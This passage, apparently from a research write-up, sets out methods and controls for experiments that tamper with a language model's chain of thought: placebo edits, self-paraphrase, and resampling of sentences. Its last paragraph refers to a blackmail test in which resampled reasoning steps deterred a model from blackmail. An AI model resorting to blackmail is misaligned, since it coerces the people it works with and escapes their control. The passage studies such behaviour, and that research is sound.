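Small effects take large samples to detect. With 200 different problems in each condition, the 6-point difference would fall just short of statistical significance. With 1,000 problems it would be clear, but the 4-point interaction still wouldn't be. Using the same problems in all four conditions usually helps, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

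Altered content in the model's own wording is the hardest condition to create, because the model wouldn't normally write the altered step at that point. Researchers can resample until the model makes a suitable mistake, or show the model samples of its own reasoning and ask it to imitate them. The second method nearly stopped Claude models from noticing inserted opinions. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to vary opinion and wording separately, but nobody seems to have done this with reasoning about problems that have a right answer.

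### Controls

Five controls would catch most of these errors:

- *An untampered baseline.* The researcher cuts the chain at the same point and lets the model continue without an edit. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* includes something similar. When the inserted reasoning supported the same action as the prompt, the model's first choice matched the reasoning 98.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% when they conflicted. Without the first figure, it would be unclear how much the conflict mattered.
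- *A placebo edit.* The researcher goes through the whole editing procedure but changes nothing that should matter, for example by replacing a sentence with a resampled one that makes the same point. If accuracy still falls, the procedure itself is doing harm. The attention patterns from edited runs had this role in the addition experiment.
- *A self-paraphrase.* The words change, but the style stays the tested model's own.
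- *A doubt-preserving paraphrase.* The style changes, but the doubt expressions stay, and the researcher counts them before and after.
- *Resampling.* The replacement comes from the model itself at that exact point, so it fits the context. Someone who doesn't know the source of each sentence should check that resampled and handwritten sentences make the same point. The method is expensive, since Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations per sentence to measure its effect, and it can't supply a sentence that the model would never write.

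Combining the last control with a paraphrase would also show why the resampled sentences in the blackmail test were so effective. Another model would reword each sentence without changing its meaning or position. If the reworded version of "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess" still deterred blackmail, the suggestion itself made the difference. If it no longer did, the original model's wording mattered.
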